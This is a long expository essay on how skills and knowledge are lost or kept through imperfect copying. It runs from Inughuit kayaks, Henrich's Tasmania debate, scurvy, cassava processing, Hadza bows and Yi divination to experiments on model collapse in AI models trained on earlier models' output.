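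However, an epidemic in the 1820s can't have caused these losses. Hastrup and colleagues report that kayaks, bows and fish spears had already disappeared by 1818, when the British naval officer John Ross met the Inughuit and noted that they believed themselves to be alone in the world.

A kayak found in 1921 at Morris Bay, north of where the Inughuit lived, gives some idea of when the loss happened. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, radiocarbon-dated pieces of caribou antler from it and found them surprisingly recent. After comparing the kayak with other finds from the region, they concluded that people there had built kayaks to a local design until shortly before the colonial period.

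If Walls and colleagues are right, the skill probably disappeared within a few generations before 1818. That timing fits a sudden loss of experts, which an earlier epidemic could have caused, better than centuries of failed copying. Changes in the ice or a shortage of wood could also explain the disappearance. Kayaks are useful only on open water, which varies in extent, and ocean currents bring little driftwood to the region. Dated bows and fish spears would help distinguish these explanations. If all three tools disappeared together, a change in the ice would be an unlikely cause, because people can use a bow on land.

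The Inughuit went without the missing tools for more than 40 years, then adopted them within a few years of meeting people who knew how to make them. *Living in an oasis* describes how Qillarsuaq left southern Baffin Island in the early 1840s and joined the Inughuit in the early 1860s. He decided to leave about six years later, but by then the migrants had taught the Inughuit to make the tools.

The Inughuit's quick adoption of the tools suggests that the tools were worth having and that the materials were available, at least by the 1860s. This is evidence against the idea that the Inughuit had given up the tools for good reason, though conditions may have improved since the tools disappeared. It also shows that a lost skill can be recovered if another population still has it. The Baffin Islanders could help because they hadn't suffered whatever misfortune had struck the Inughuit.

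People can sometimes relearn a lost technique from a surviving object instead of a living teacher. After European contact, Tongan weavers lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and people have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. Henrich and colleagues report that the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women who were learning the technique and used their results to estimate α (the copying loss) and β (the spread between learners) in Henrich's equation. The women's skill followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed, and Bell's analysis suggests that the skill could easily decline if the instructors weren't good enough. These estimates apply to one craft and one group of learners. They make Henrich's account more plausible in general, but they don't show that Tasmanian bone points were hard to copy.

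### Whom foragers learn from

Vaesen and colleagues doubt Henrich's assumption that people in small-scale societies seek out the most skilled person to copy, because most studies find that these people learn mainly from their parents. They conclude that there is no evidence that any ancient population learned as Henrich assumed.

Henrich and colleagues reply that people first learn from their parents and later from others who are clearly better. Surveys tend to record only the first stage. When researchers asked Aka foragers in central Africa who had taught them, most named a parent. But the same study reports that young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters and to heal from respected shamans. The Aka had also recently adopted the crossbow, so knowledge of it could not have come down from earlier generations.

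Robert Aunger's study of food taboos among farmers and foragers in the Congo Basin compared people's behaviour, and its results differed from those of a study that relied on people's answers. People learned the taboos from their parents in adolescence, but after the age of about 20 they changed them to match those of people outside the family. Food taboos are a poor test of selective copying, though, because it is hard to tell which taboos work.

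The Khanty of Siberia provide better evidence. Sons learn to make skis from their fathers, then experiment or copy other people's designs. When the Khanty began using snowmobiles, their traditional sledges couldn't withstand the strain. One man made a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn ones, and his design spread through relatives to other communities. The snowmobiles provided an environmental test of the sledges, and people could see which ones survived.

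Both sides cite the Khanty study. Vaesen and colleagues emphasise that people there also copied the majority or relied on their own experience, depending on what they were learning. The field evidence shows that foragers sometimes copy selectively. This is enough for Henrich's mechanism to work to some extent, but it falls far short of his assumption that every learner finds the best person on the island.

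### The late Stone Age

The same dispute extends to the late Stone Age, when new tools and art appeared at different times in different parts of the world. Powell, Shennan and Thomas attributed these changes to population growth. They used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had at the start of its late Stone Age, and found that these dates matched the archaeological ones reasonably well in several regions.

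Vaesen and colleagues object that the model predicts improvement whenever a population grows, so reaching Europe's density shouldn't matter. They compared the archaeological dates with the times when populations began to grow and found clear mismatches in Africa, Australia and much of Asia. The problem is worse with newer genetic estimates, which suggest that Africa's population was shrinking when the new tools appeared there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and that Europe's was at a low point.

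Vaesen and colleagues claim the model assumes that people always choose more complex tools as their numbers grow. Henrich and colleagues deny this. Their reply answers a theoretical criticism but doesn't settle the dates. Genetic estimates of ancient populations depend heavily on the data and method, and they don't show how often groups met. They are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion on either side.

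### Comparing toolkits

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing societies that Europeans described at about the time of contact. They usually measure toolkits as the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt did, by counting the kinds of tool each society used to get food and the number of distinct parts in each tool. A plain wooden spear has one part, while a harpoon with a separate head, shaft and line has at least three.

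Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied the fishing tools of ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Earlier tests had found no effect of population size, but they used groups on continents, whose contact with each other nobody had measured. Ten societies are too few to separate several possible causes, and Read disputes Kline and Boyd's result in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*.

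Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size together with at least one other possible cause. Two found an effect of population: Kline and Boyd's, and one covering 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Of the six that didn't, four found that toolkit complexity was related only to environmental risk, and a fifth found that it was related to both risk and how often people moved. The sixth paper argued that changes in ecological and demographic conditions were a better explanation than population size.

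Henrich and colleagues dispute the count, saying that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and another contained no statistical test. They also accuse Vaesen and colleagues of ignoring eight studies that supported a population effect in languages, cities, archaeological sites and other apes. Counting studies is therefore a poor way to settle the question, and the quality of the population figures matters more.

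### Population size and contact

A local group's census population can be far smaller than *N*, the pool of connected learners in Henrich's model, if its members trade, marry and hold rituals with their neighbours. The negative studies of North American foragers treated nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups as if each had developed its tools separately, but Shoshone groups intermarried and gathered for yearly rituals. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money.

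The census figures are also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the estimates used in several of these studies with another set for 15 groups in western North America, and only one figure matched. The two estimates were 360 and 3,900 for the North Foothills Yokuts, and 170 and 7,032 for the Mono Lake Paiute. Random errors of this size make a real relationship look weaker. If half of the variation in the population figures is error, a simple regression will on average estimate the effect at half its true size.

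These are good reasons to distrust a negative result, but they are not a positive result themselves. Contact can also become an excuse for any society that doesn't fit, as Henrich's 2006 reply to Read shows. He added up the parts of the most complicated tool in each of Oswalt's four categories. He then predicted each society's score from its climate, since people in colder places tend to have more complicated tools. Climate explained half of the variation in scores.

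| Society | Actual score | Score expected from climate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 7 | 27.4 |
| Tiwi (islands north of Australia) | 6 | 14.6 |
| Yahgan (Tierra del Fuego) | 23 | 35 |

The Tiwi, like the Tasmanians, had little contact with the mainland. People on Groote Eylandt, another island off northern Australia, kept in contact with the mainland, and their score was only slightly below the expected one. This comparison is some of Henrich's best evidence, because the two places have the same climate measure but differed in contact.

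The other cases are less convincing. The Andaman Islanders had more complicated tools than their climate predicted. Henrich thought contact with Asia might explain this, but admitted he had little evidence for it. He attributed the Yahgan's low score to their weak connections with the rest of South America. Yet in 2004 he had argued that Fuegian tools were more complex than Tasmanian ones partly because the Fuegians had substantial contact with people farther north. The two statements are compatible if the Yahgan had more contact than the Tasmanians but less than most other societies, but nobody can check this without a measure of contact.

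Read's analysis also had a problem, because he had raised the climate measure only for Tasmania, from 12.62 to 19.12. The change made Tasmania's simple tools look less surprising, but it classified Tasmania as tropical.

A fair test would measure contact between groups before looking at their tools. Traded stone can be used to measure it. About 2,500 years ago, people in Tasmania were using stone from a quarry 80 kilometres away, which suggests that groups there were in touch with each other. Marriage records or shared words could be used for more recent societies.

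### Risk and specialisation

Environmental risk is the main alternative to population size as an explanation for how rich foragers' toolkits are. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, specialised tools can protect people when a source of food fails, so riskier places should have richer toolkits. If seals are the only winter food and surface at a breathing hole for only a few seconds, a hunter who misses may go hungry, so a complicated harpoon that holds the seal is worth the effort. Where food is varied and easy to gather, a digging stick may be enough.

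Read and Andersson say in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools support the risk explanation. Vaesen and colleagues, who are also sceptical of population size as an explanation, note that some studies found no effect of risk and conclude that it probably isn't a universal cause. Risk and population size can also act together. Risk may determine which tools people need, while the number of people who share knowledge may limit which of those tools they can keep.

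Population size seems to matter more among farmers and herders. In a sample of 40 such groups, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still described the evidence as mixed, and noted that population might predict toolkits better among food producers than among foragers.

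This difference has at least three possible reasons. Farmers may depend less on tools that protect them against the failure of wild food. The population figures for farmers may also be better. Henrich and colleagues point out that one sample of food producers consisted largely of separate peoples, from small islands to countries as large as Vietnam, rather than neighbouring bands. Finally, larger farming societies have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters.

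Specialisation can raise skill without the mechanism in Henrich's model. A full-time smith gets better through practice, even though fewer people now learn the craft. Neither of the two positive studies that Vaesen and colleagues counted took this into account, so their results may partly reflect specialisation. Henrich and colleagues agree that specialisation matters but think it partly results from accumulated knowledge, because people have to divide up a society's skills when there are too many for one person to learn. If they are right, a study that removes the effect of specialisation would also remove part of the effect of population.

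The direction of cause is also uncertain. Read and Andersson suggest that complex culture produces dense populations more often than the reverse, since better tools and farming methods can feed more people. They accept that population size matters when a technology needs many people to support it. Comparing populations at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations, so archaeologists would need to know whether populations grew before or after their toolkits did.

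Languages avoid some of these difficulties, because a language's number of speakers is a better guide to who learns it from whom, and food shortages affect vocabulary less than they affect tools. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of basic vocabulary in Polynesia by Lindell Bromham and colleagues, which found that larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. This supports an effect of population size on how much variety people keep, but it doesn't show that their knowledge improves, since a new word for water needn't be better than the old one.

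## Historical and field cases in which feedback was weak or hidden

Small, isolated populations can lose a skill because too few people learn it. A large, well-connected society can also keep an error for decades if people seldom see its results clearly. Scurvy treatment in the British navy, cassava processing, bow making among the Hadza of Tanzania, and divination all passed from person to person fairly well. They differ mainly in how clearly people could see whether what they copied worked. Researchers picked these cases because they are striking, so they are evidence of what can happen but not of how often it happens. Errors that people corrected within a season are also unlikely to have left a record.

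### Scurvy

Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed at least 380 of the 510 men on one of the ships in George Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, chose 12 sailors whose symptoms were as similar as possible, kept them in the same quarters and gave them the same food. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* describes how he gave each of six pairs a different daily treatment. One pair received two oranges and a lemon a day for six days. Only that pair improved markedly, EBSCO reports, although the pair who drank cider got slightly better.

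Lind published his results in 1753, but the navy didn't adopt lemon juice on a large scale until 1795. Ulrich Tröhler (2003), in the James Lind Library's *James Lind and scurvy*, argues that the delay was less foolish than it looks. The navy's medical board received many suggestions about scurvy, and lemon juice was an old one. Lind also recommended vegetables that probably did nothing. He had tested fresh fruit, but because it was hard to store on long voyages, he advised making a concentrate, called rob, by heating the juice for several hours. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, so later observers who thought they were testing Lind's cure saw no benefit from the rob.

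The main rival was malt wort, an infusion of unfermented malt. It was cheap, kept well, and fit the theory that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction. James Cook carried it on his second voyage, which lasted more than three years, and none of his 118 men died of scurvy. Cook gave the wort much of the credit, but his crew had also eaten fresh vegetables whenever they could get them, so no one could tell from the voyage which of the two had worked.

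Lind was well placed to settle the matter, having seen 1,146 cases of scurvy in his first two years at Haslar, a naval hospital. He gave malt wort to 130 patients for two weeks while keeping them away from fruit and vegetables, which was a much fairer test than Cook's. But he reported mainly that the patients enjoyed it and that it didn't upset their stomachs, and he never published how many recovered.

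Opinion changed after naval doctors such as Gilbert Blane began keeping numerical records of whole fleets during the American War of Independence. In 1793 a fleet with plenty of lemon juice reached Madras without scurvy after 19 weeks at sea. It hadn't stopped at any port on the way, so fresh vegetables couldn't explain the result. Blane, who had joined the medical board, used this voyage to persuade the Admiralty. In the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars, the fleet sent only two cases of scurvy to the naval hospital at Haslar.

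The people who could have acted sooner against scurvy had little personal reason to. The disease mostly spared officers, according to Popular Science's *It took centuries (and vitamins) for doctors to finally stop scurvy*, and forcing new men into service seemed easier than paying for prevention. Yet scurvy limited what the navy could do. Robert Finlayson, a naval surgeon quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1940), reported that experienced officers thought the long blockade of France would have been impossible without controlling the disease.

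The navy later switched from lemons to West Indian limes and lost much of what it had gained. Bark Europa, a sailing-ship operator, says that limes were easier to get from British colonies and were more acidic, which fitted the putrefaction theory. They also contained much less vitamin C, and processing removed more of it. This was lossy copying, in which the navy kept the remedy's sourness but lost much of the vitamin C that prevented scurvy.

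Few people noticed that the cure had got worse, because steamships had shortened voyages. As the science magazine BlueSci explains, sailors now spent so little time without fresh food that weak lime juice was usually enough to prevent scurvy. The conditions that would have revealed the problem had largely disappeared just as the juice became weaker.

In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich in Norway rediscovered the cure for scurvy by accident. While studying beriberi, another disease caused by a poor diet, they fed guinea pigs a restricted diet, and the animals developed scurvy instead. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but the BBC's *James Lind* lists guinea pigs among the exceptions, along with humans and monkeys. Holst and Frølich would probably have found nothing if they had used a different laboratory animal.

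### Cassava

Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root, release dangerous amounts of cyanide, but they are the staple food of the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, suggest that people came to prefer the toxic varieties because those varieties yield more. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day removing the cyanide. Dufour and colleagues measured the cyanide level and found that it drops at every stage of the process.

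Henrich made this procedure a leading example of copying without understanding. Boiling removes the bitterness and most of the cyanide. The small amount of cyanide that remains may cause goitre or nerve damage, but so slowly that people would struggle to connect the illness with the food. A woman who stopped after boiling would save time and see no harm. Henrich concluded that women complete the later steps because people tend to trust tradition and copy the majority.

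Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that anyone needs to copy blindly here. The early steps are hard work, but they prevent a bitter taste and sudden sickness, which anyone would notice. The last step is mostly a few days' wait. Dufour told them that waiting gives the bread a sourer taste and a more breadlike texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer. Mercier and Morin concede that people may have learned to like the taste from already making bread this way. They suggest testing this by offering people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

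Their explanation gives Tukanoan women a reason for the last step that has nothing to do with cyanide. If they are right, people test the bread for taste and become safer as a side effect. This works as long as the tastiest bread is also the safest. If a new variety or recipe tasted good after less waiting, the bread could be less safe without the people eating it noticing.

Cassava came to Africa from South America. In a popular version of the story, it arrived without the processing method and has poisoned people ever since. Badly processed bitter cassava has certainly harmed some people. Those who eat it with little protein can develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 published cases up to 2009, while an unofficial estimate put the number in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone at 100,000 in 2000. Children over three and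 women of childbearing age are at greater risk than men.

But many of the communities with konzo have effective methods. In Kahemba, a badly affected part of the DRC, women soak the roots, and the recommended time is three to four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often take shortcuts during droughts or when cassava is selling well. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated an outbreak in Mozambique in 1981, recalled that everyone there knew the roots needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, and farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Better teaching would not have solved this problem, because the farmers already knew how to process the roots but were too hungry to wait.

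Drought can also make the method itself inadequate, because plants that lack water produce more cyanide, sometimes more than the usual processing can remove. A woman who follows her mother's method exactly may then poison her family because her knowledge is out of date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a method works before they can adapt it to new conditions. Someone who knew that soaking removes a poison, and that drought increases it, would have a reason to soak the roots for longer.

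Konzo appears after only several weeks of a bad diet, yet people have still found its cause hard to identify. One difficulty is that most people who eat the same food do not develop it. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* gives a usual prevalence of 1% to 5% in affected areas. If each person had an independent 3% risk, a household of six would have an 83% chance of seeing no cases. Protein also makes a large difference. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes three outbreaks in which people of the same ethnic group living only 5 kilometres away had almost no konzo because they ate more fish or game.

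Because the evidence was so confusing, some people in the Congo attributed konzo to sorcery, and health workers in Mozambique at first suspected a virus. Finding out how far the 1981 outbreak had spread took a two-month search. Milder harm is even easier to miss. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that otherwise healthy schoolchildren in konzo areas show cognitive impairment compared with children elsewhere.

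People seem readier to change their methods when they can see the harm. Aid workers have taught villagers to wet cassava flour before cooking it, which lets much of the cyanide escape. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* found that 30% to 40% of households in two Mozambican villages adopted this, and fewer in a third, at a time of normal rain and few new cases of konzo. In parts of the DRC where konzo occurs every year, 68% to 94% did. The places probably differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

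### Hadza bows

Bows are a useful contrast with cassava because a hunter finds out within seconds whether his arrow has hit. Hadza men in Tanzania have plenty of practice with bows. More than 95% of them own one, and bows supply most of the meat they eat. Boys start imitating bow makers at about three years old.

In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) investigated how well the makers understand their bows. They interviewed 64 skilled makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). The makers predicted how small changes would affect an arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. For example, they were asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat farther from the bow.

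Harris and colleagues compared the answers with engineering research and found that the makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than an effort to improve performance. No maker clearly knew more than the rest, and there was no statistical evidence that older men knew more than younger ones.

The lack of an age difference is surprising, since the oldest men had decades more experience. A likely reason is that a hunter rarely shoots two bows that differ in only one feature, so he can learn that a bow is good without learning which feature makes it good. Participants in the wheel experiment similarly improved a device they understood only in part. A bow maker can hold a mistaken belief about bows all his life and it will do little damage, provided he keeps copying a design that works.

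With 64 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of age. A man might also adjust a bow skilfully without being able to predict the result in an interview. Above all, we can't tell from living makers' beliefs what the people who first developed these bows understood. Harris doesn't see copying and causal understanding as rival explanations, since the makers evidently relied on both.

### Divination

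Nearly every known society has used divination, the attempt to discover hidden facts by supernatural means. Many scholars explain it by its side effects, such as calming people, settling disputes or strengthening rulers. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people mostly use it because they want correct information. Ancient Greek generals, for example, repeated a divination before important decisions. If they had only wanted to raise morale, they would have had little reason to repeat it after a favourable answer. Hong and Henrich add that the side effects usually depend on people believing the answers. This is convincing for morale but less so for disputes, which people can settle by tossing a coin.

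They did their fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples in south-west China who have access to hospitals. Of 76 villagers, 96% thought some diviners were better than others. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% of them said it never works.

The Yi have a procedure for checking a diviner's advice. To treat an illness, a diviner stirs egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to learn which animal the patient should sacrifice. A doubtful client can ask a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the signs are bad, the client repeats the process until they are good.

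If the cracks look favourable half the time, whichever animal the first diviner named, then the second diviner, acting as verifier, rejects half of all proposals. This check may seem strict, but its verdict carries no information, so the accepted proposals are no better than the rejected ones. Each client always ends up with a proposal that has passed, after two attempts on average.

Patients eventually find out whether they recover, but not whether the sacrifice helped. If 60% of patients would get better anyway, a useless sacrifice will seem to work 60% of the time. The villagers' average of 64% could therefore be a fairly accurate account of what they had seen. They didn't know the recovery rate of similar patients who made no sacrifice.

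People also hear about successes more often than failures. Diviners advertise their correct predictions, and clients who admit to a failure may seem to be breaking with custom. When people discuss a failure, they tend to blame a mistake in the ritual or an unskilled diviner. If a third of failures went unreported in the example above, the apparent success rate would rise from 60% to 69%.

Hong and Henrich simulated how such beliefs develop over generations. The practice gave a good result 10% of the time. People started with a prior expectation, then learned from others' reports and behaviour and from their own experience. When the prior was equivalent to having seen one success, the average person ended up believing that the practice worked 11% of the time. With priors equivalent to 10 and 20 successes, this rose to 22% and 34%. The prior never lost its influence, as in Griffiths and Kalish's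 chains.

Behaviour can mislead observers as well. If a cure is worth ten times the diviner's fee, someone who gives the diviner a 15% chance of being right should still pay. A neighbour who sees the payment may conclude that the client is confident in the diviner. In the simulation, this mistake by itself raised the average belief only slightly, from about 10% to 14%.

China and Japan kept various kinds of divination for thousands of years, and Hong and Henrich think societies often need outside influence to give it up. Many of the villagers they met preferred modern medicine because it visibly worked, which suggests that a better alternative persuades people more than repeated failure does. Relying on divination can still be dangerous. A local doctor said patients who tried traditional healing first often reached hospital late, for example after appendicitis had become acute.

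### Making a test where life doesn't supply one

The four cases differ in how soon people saw a result, what made it hard to interpret, who paid for mistakes and whether anyone counted them:

| Case | Time until a result | What obscured the cause | Who mainly bore the cost | Who counted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scurvy | Weeks at sea | Fresh food, several remedies at once | Ordinary sailors | Naval doctors, eventually |
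| Cassava | Hours for acute poisoning, weeks for konzo, longer for other harm | Drought, differences in protein, low risk per person | Women and children in poor areas | Investigators, after outbreaks |
| Hadza bows | Seconds | Many features acting together | The hunter and those he feeds | Each hunter, informally |
| Divination for illness | Often days or weeks | Recovery without treatment | The patient | Hardly anyone |

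People treating scurvy and people consulting diviners had no good comparison, but they saw results fairly quickly, so delay doesn't explain how long their errors lasted. Scurvy appeared on the *Salisbury* after about a month at sea, but the navy took 42 years to act on Lind's results. A sick person often recovers or gets worse within days of seeing a diviner, yet divination has lasted for millennia.

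A controlled trial creates a comparison by treating similar people differently at the same time. Lind's 12 scurvy patients shared a ship, a diet and a stage of the disease, so those factors couldn't explain why one pair did better. Cook had no such comparison, since everyone on his ships had access to both malt wort and fresh vegetables.

Repeating a trial makes it much easier to rule out luck. Suppose that none of Lind's treatments worked and that two of the 12 men were about to recover anyway. Those two would belong to the same pair one time in 11, and whatever that pair had taken would look like a cure. If Lind had repeated the trial with 12 new patients, two of whom were also about to recover, the chance that both would be in the citrus pair would have been only one in 66, because the first trial had already determined which treatment had to succeed. The chance of both coincidences is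 one in 726.

A trial tests only the version of a treatment used in it. The navy needed separate trials of the heated rob and, a century later, of lime juice. Guinea pigs eventually made such tests easy. Researchers could give the animals scurvy in a few weeks and compare foods directly, even though faster ships had made the disease rare among sailors.

Hong and Henrich say science also solves the problem of unreported failures, because researchers combine the results of many trials instead of relying on anecdotes. This works only if researchers publish their failed trials. A review of only successful trials would have the same bias as a village that talks only about successful diviners.

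Critical social learning requires each person to check what they have copied, but an ordinary sailor can't run a trial. Science makes checking practical by having a few specialists do it for everyone else. Most people then have to take the results on trust, and a respected authority may be wrong. Cook described the benefits of malt wort to the Royal Society in 1776, and Tröhler thinks that Cook and the society's president, Sir John Pringle, delayed the general use of lemon juice. Pringle had, however, asked for more trials of the pure juice.

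## Experiments that train AI models on untested output

Sailors with scurvy and the clients of Yi diviners saw some results, even if these were hard to interpret. Researchers can cut AI models off from the world almost entirely by training each one on the previous model's output without checking whether that output is right. They can also run the same history several times and count what disappears, which nobody can do for Tasmania.

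### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights that Meta had trained on general text. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each actual token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered it from 115 to 34.

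The fine-tuned model then read every 64-token block of the articles and wrote the next 64 tokens. These continuations became the training data for the next model, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity on real articles got worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

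Two details of the design probably had opposite effects. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so unusual wording was less likely to survive than the model's probabilities implied. But every generation continued passages that people had written, so human writing still influenced the output each time.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found a similar decline in image generators. When each generation trained only on earlier models' pictures, faces developed an increasingly strong cross-hatched pattern, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation. People who use image generators tend to favour the best-looking results, so the researchers also tried a setting that makes the output more typical. The digits then stayed legible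 but lost variety faster, until the models produced little more than one version of each.

Adding the same real pictures to every generation's training data slowed the decline. Adding enough new real pictures each time prevented it.

### How a rare word disappears

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to sampling error, which would occur even if every model learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a text of 30,000 words contains the word "heliotrope" once. A perfect model learns that the word's frequency is one in 30,000 and writes a new text of the same length. The word appears once on average in the new text, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all, a 37% chance that it appears once, and a 26% chance that it appears more often.

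If it appears twice, the next model learns the higher frequency, so good luck carries over. If it doesn't appear, the next model has never seen the word and can't write it. The process isn't biased against "heliotrope", but zero is the one count from which a word can't recover. Repeating the calculation gives these chances that a word has disappeared:

| Times the word appears at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 12 generations |
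|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 23% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never |

Rare content therefore disappears while common content looks untouched, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

Real models also add errors when they are too simple to represent their data or when training does not find the best fit. These errors can remove some of the original content and introduce content that was never there.

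### Keeping the old data

The simplest remedy is to keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model's stories replaced the previous training data in one condition and were added to all earlier data in the other. Neither condition added new human text.

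They measured loss, the average of −log *p* on stories the models hadn't seen. For a model with 9 million weights, loss started at 1.82. Under replacement, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. Under accumulation, it was 1.74 in the fourth generation. Models with up to 126 million weights showed the same contrast.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers replaced the old data with a synthetic set that grew just as fast. Loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so most of the benefit came from keeping the older data.

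They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, in which each model is a straight line fit to noisy points that the previous line generated. If the squared error after one round is 1, replacement adds another 1 every round. Under accumulation, the newest batch in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the line 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

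| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all later batches | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The slight drop in loss under accumulation, from 1.82 to 1.74, is more likely to mean that the models hadn't finished learning the original stories than that knowledge was compounding. In a run with a fifth of the stories, loss fell from 2.56 to 2.28 over four generations of accumulation. But training the first model on the same stories three times instead of once brought its loss down to 1.99, a larger improvement than adding three generations of imitations produced.

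Keeping the data worked less well for a face generator: error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories became rare in the pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used as "real" data, so models can evidently learn from another model's output without progressive decline, provided that the output stays available in its original form.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) generalises this point to networks of models that learn from each other. According to the paper, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources. It collapses if its data come, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source.

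### Disagreement about what counts as collapse

Two groups of researchers described the same graph accurately but disagreed about whether it shows collapse. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the distance between generated faces and real ones doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the pictures had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing.

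Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In three of them, a model's error on real data rises by any amount, rises catastrophically or rises without limit. In four others, the model's output loses variety, loses rare items, blends separate categories or contains things that never existed. In the eighth, adding data improves models less than it used to.

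One proof by Shumailov and colleagues involves several of these. It shows that if you repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, its width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders away at random, not because the curve loses variety. The handaxe pictures drifted in much the same way when people copied them.

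*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes measuring the chance that a single lineage ends up far from the truth, rather than the average error over many lineages, because developers can't realistically repeat the whole process many times.

### How much of the loss is sampling

Le tested whether real lineages follow the rate of loss predicted from sampling error. The simplest models in the study were trigram models, which estimate the next word mainly by counting which words followed the previous two. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens, and each lineage ran for 12 generations with five different random seeds. Rare words were those outside the 1,000 most frequent. The table gives the results for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. For *Moby-Dick*, the share of rare words kept was within two percentage points of the share for Darwin.

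| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept after 12 generations | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh text | 20% | none | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 60% | 1.3 times |
| All past text kept | 100% | not measured | 1.3 times |

In the middle rows, copying preserves many of the rare words that arrived in earlier generations. With 30% fresh text, for example, the fresh part contains only 40% of the rare words, but the lineage keeps 75%. The last row shows that a lineage can keep every rare word and still get worse at predicting human sentences.

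Le compared these results with neutral drift, a model from population genetics in which variants become more or less common purely by chance. The drift model draws words at random in proportion to their frequency in the previous text, then adds the fresh text, without using a language model. After 12 generations, its predictions were within 0.7 percentage points of the trigram lineages in every condition. Sampling alone therefore explains almost all of the loss of rare words in these models.

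Le equates this loss with the one in Henrich's account of small populations, with the amount of text replacing the number of learners. The comparison holds only for loss, because in neutral drift nobody chooses what to copy, so more text slows the loss but can't improve anything.

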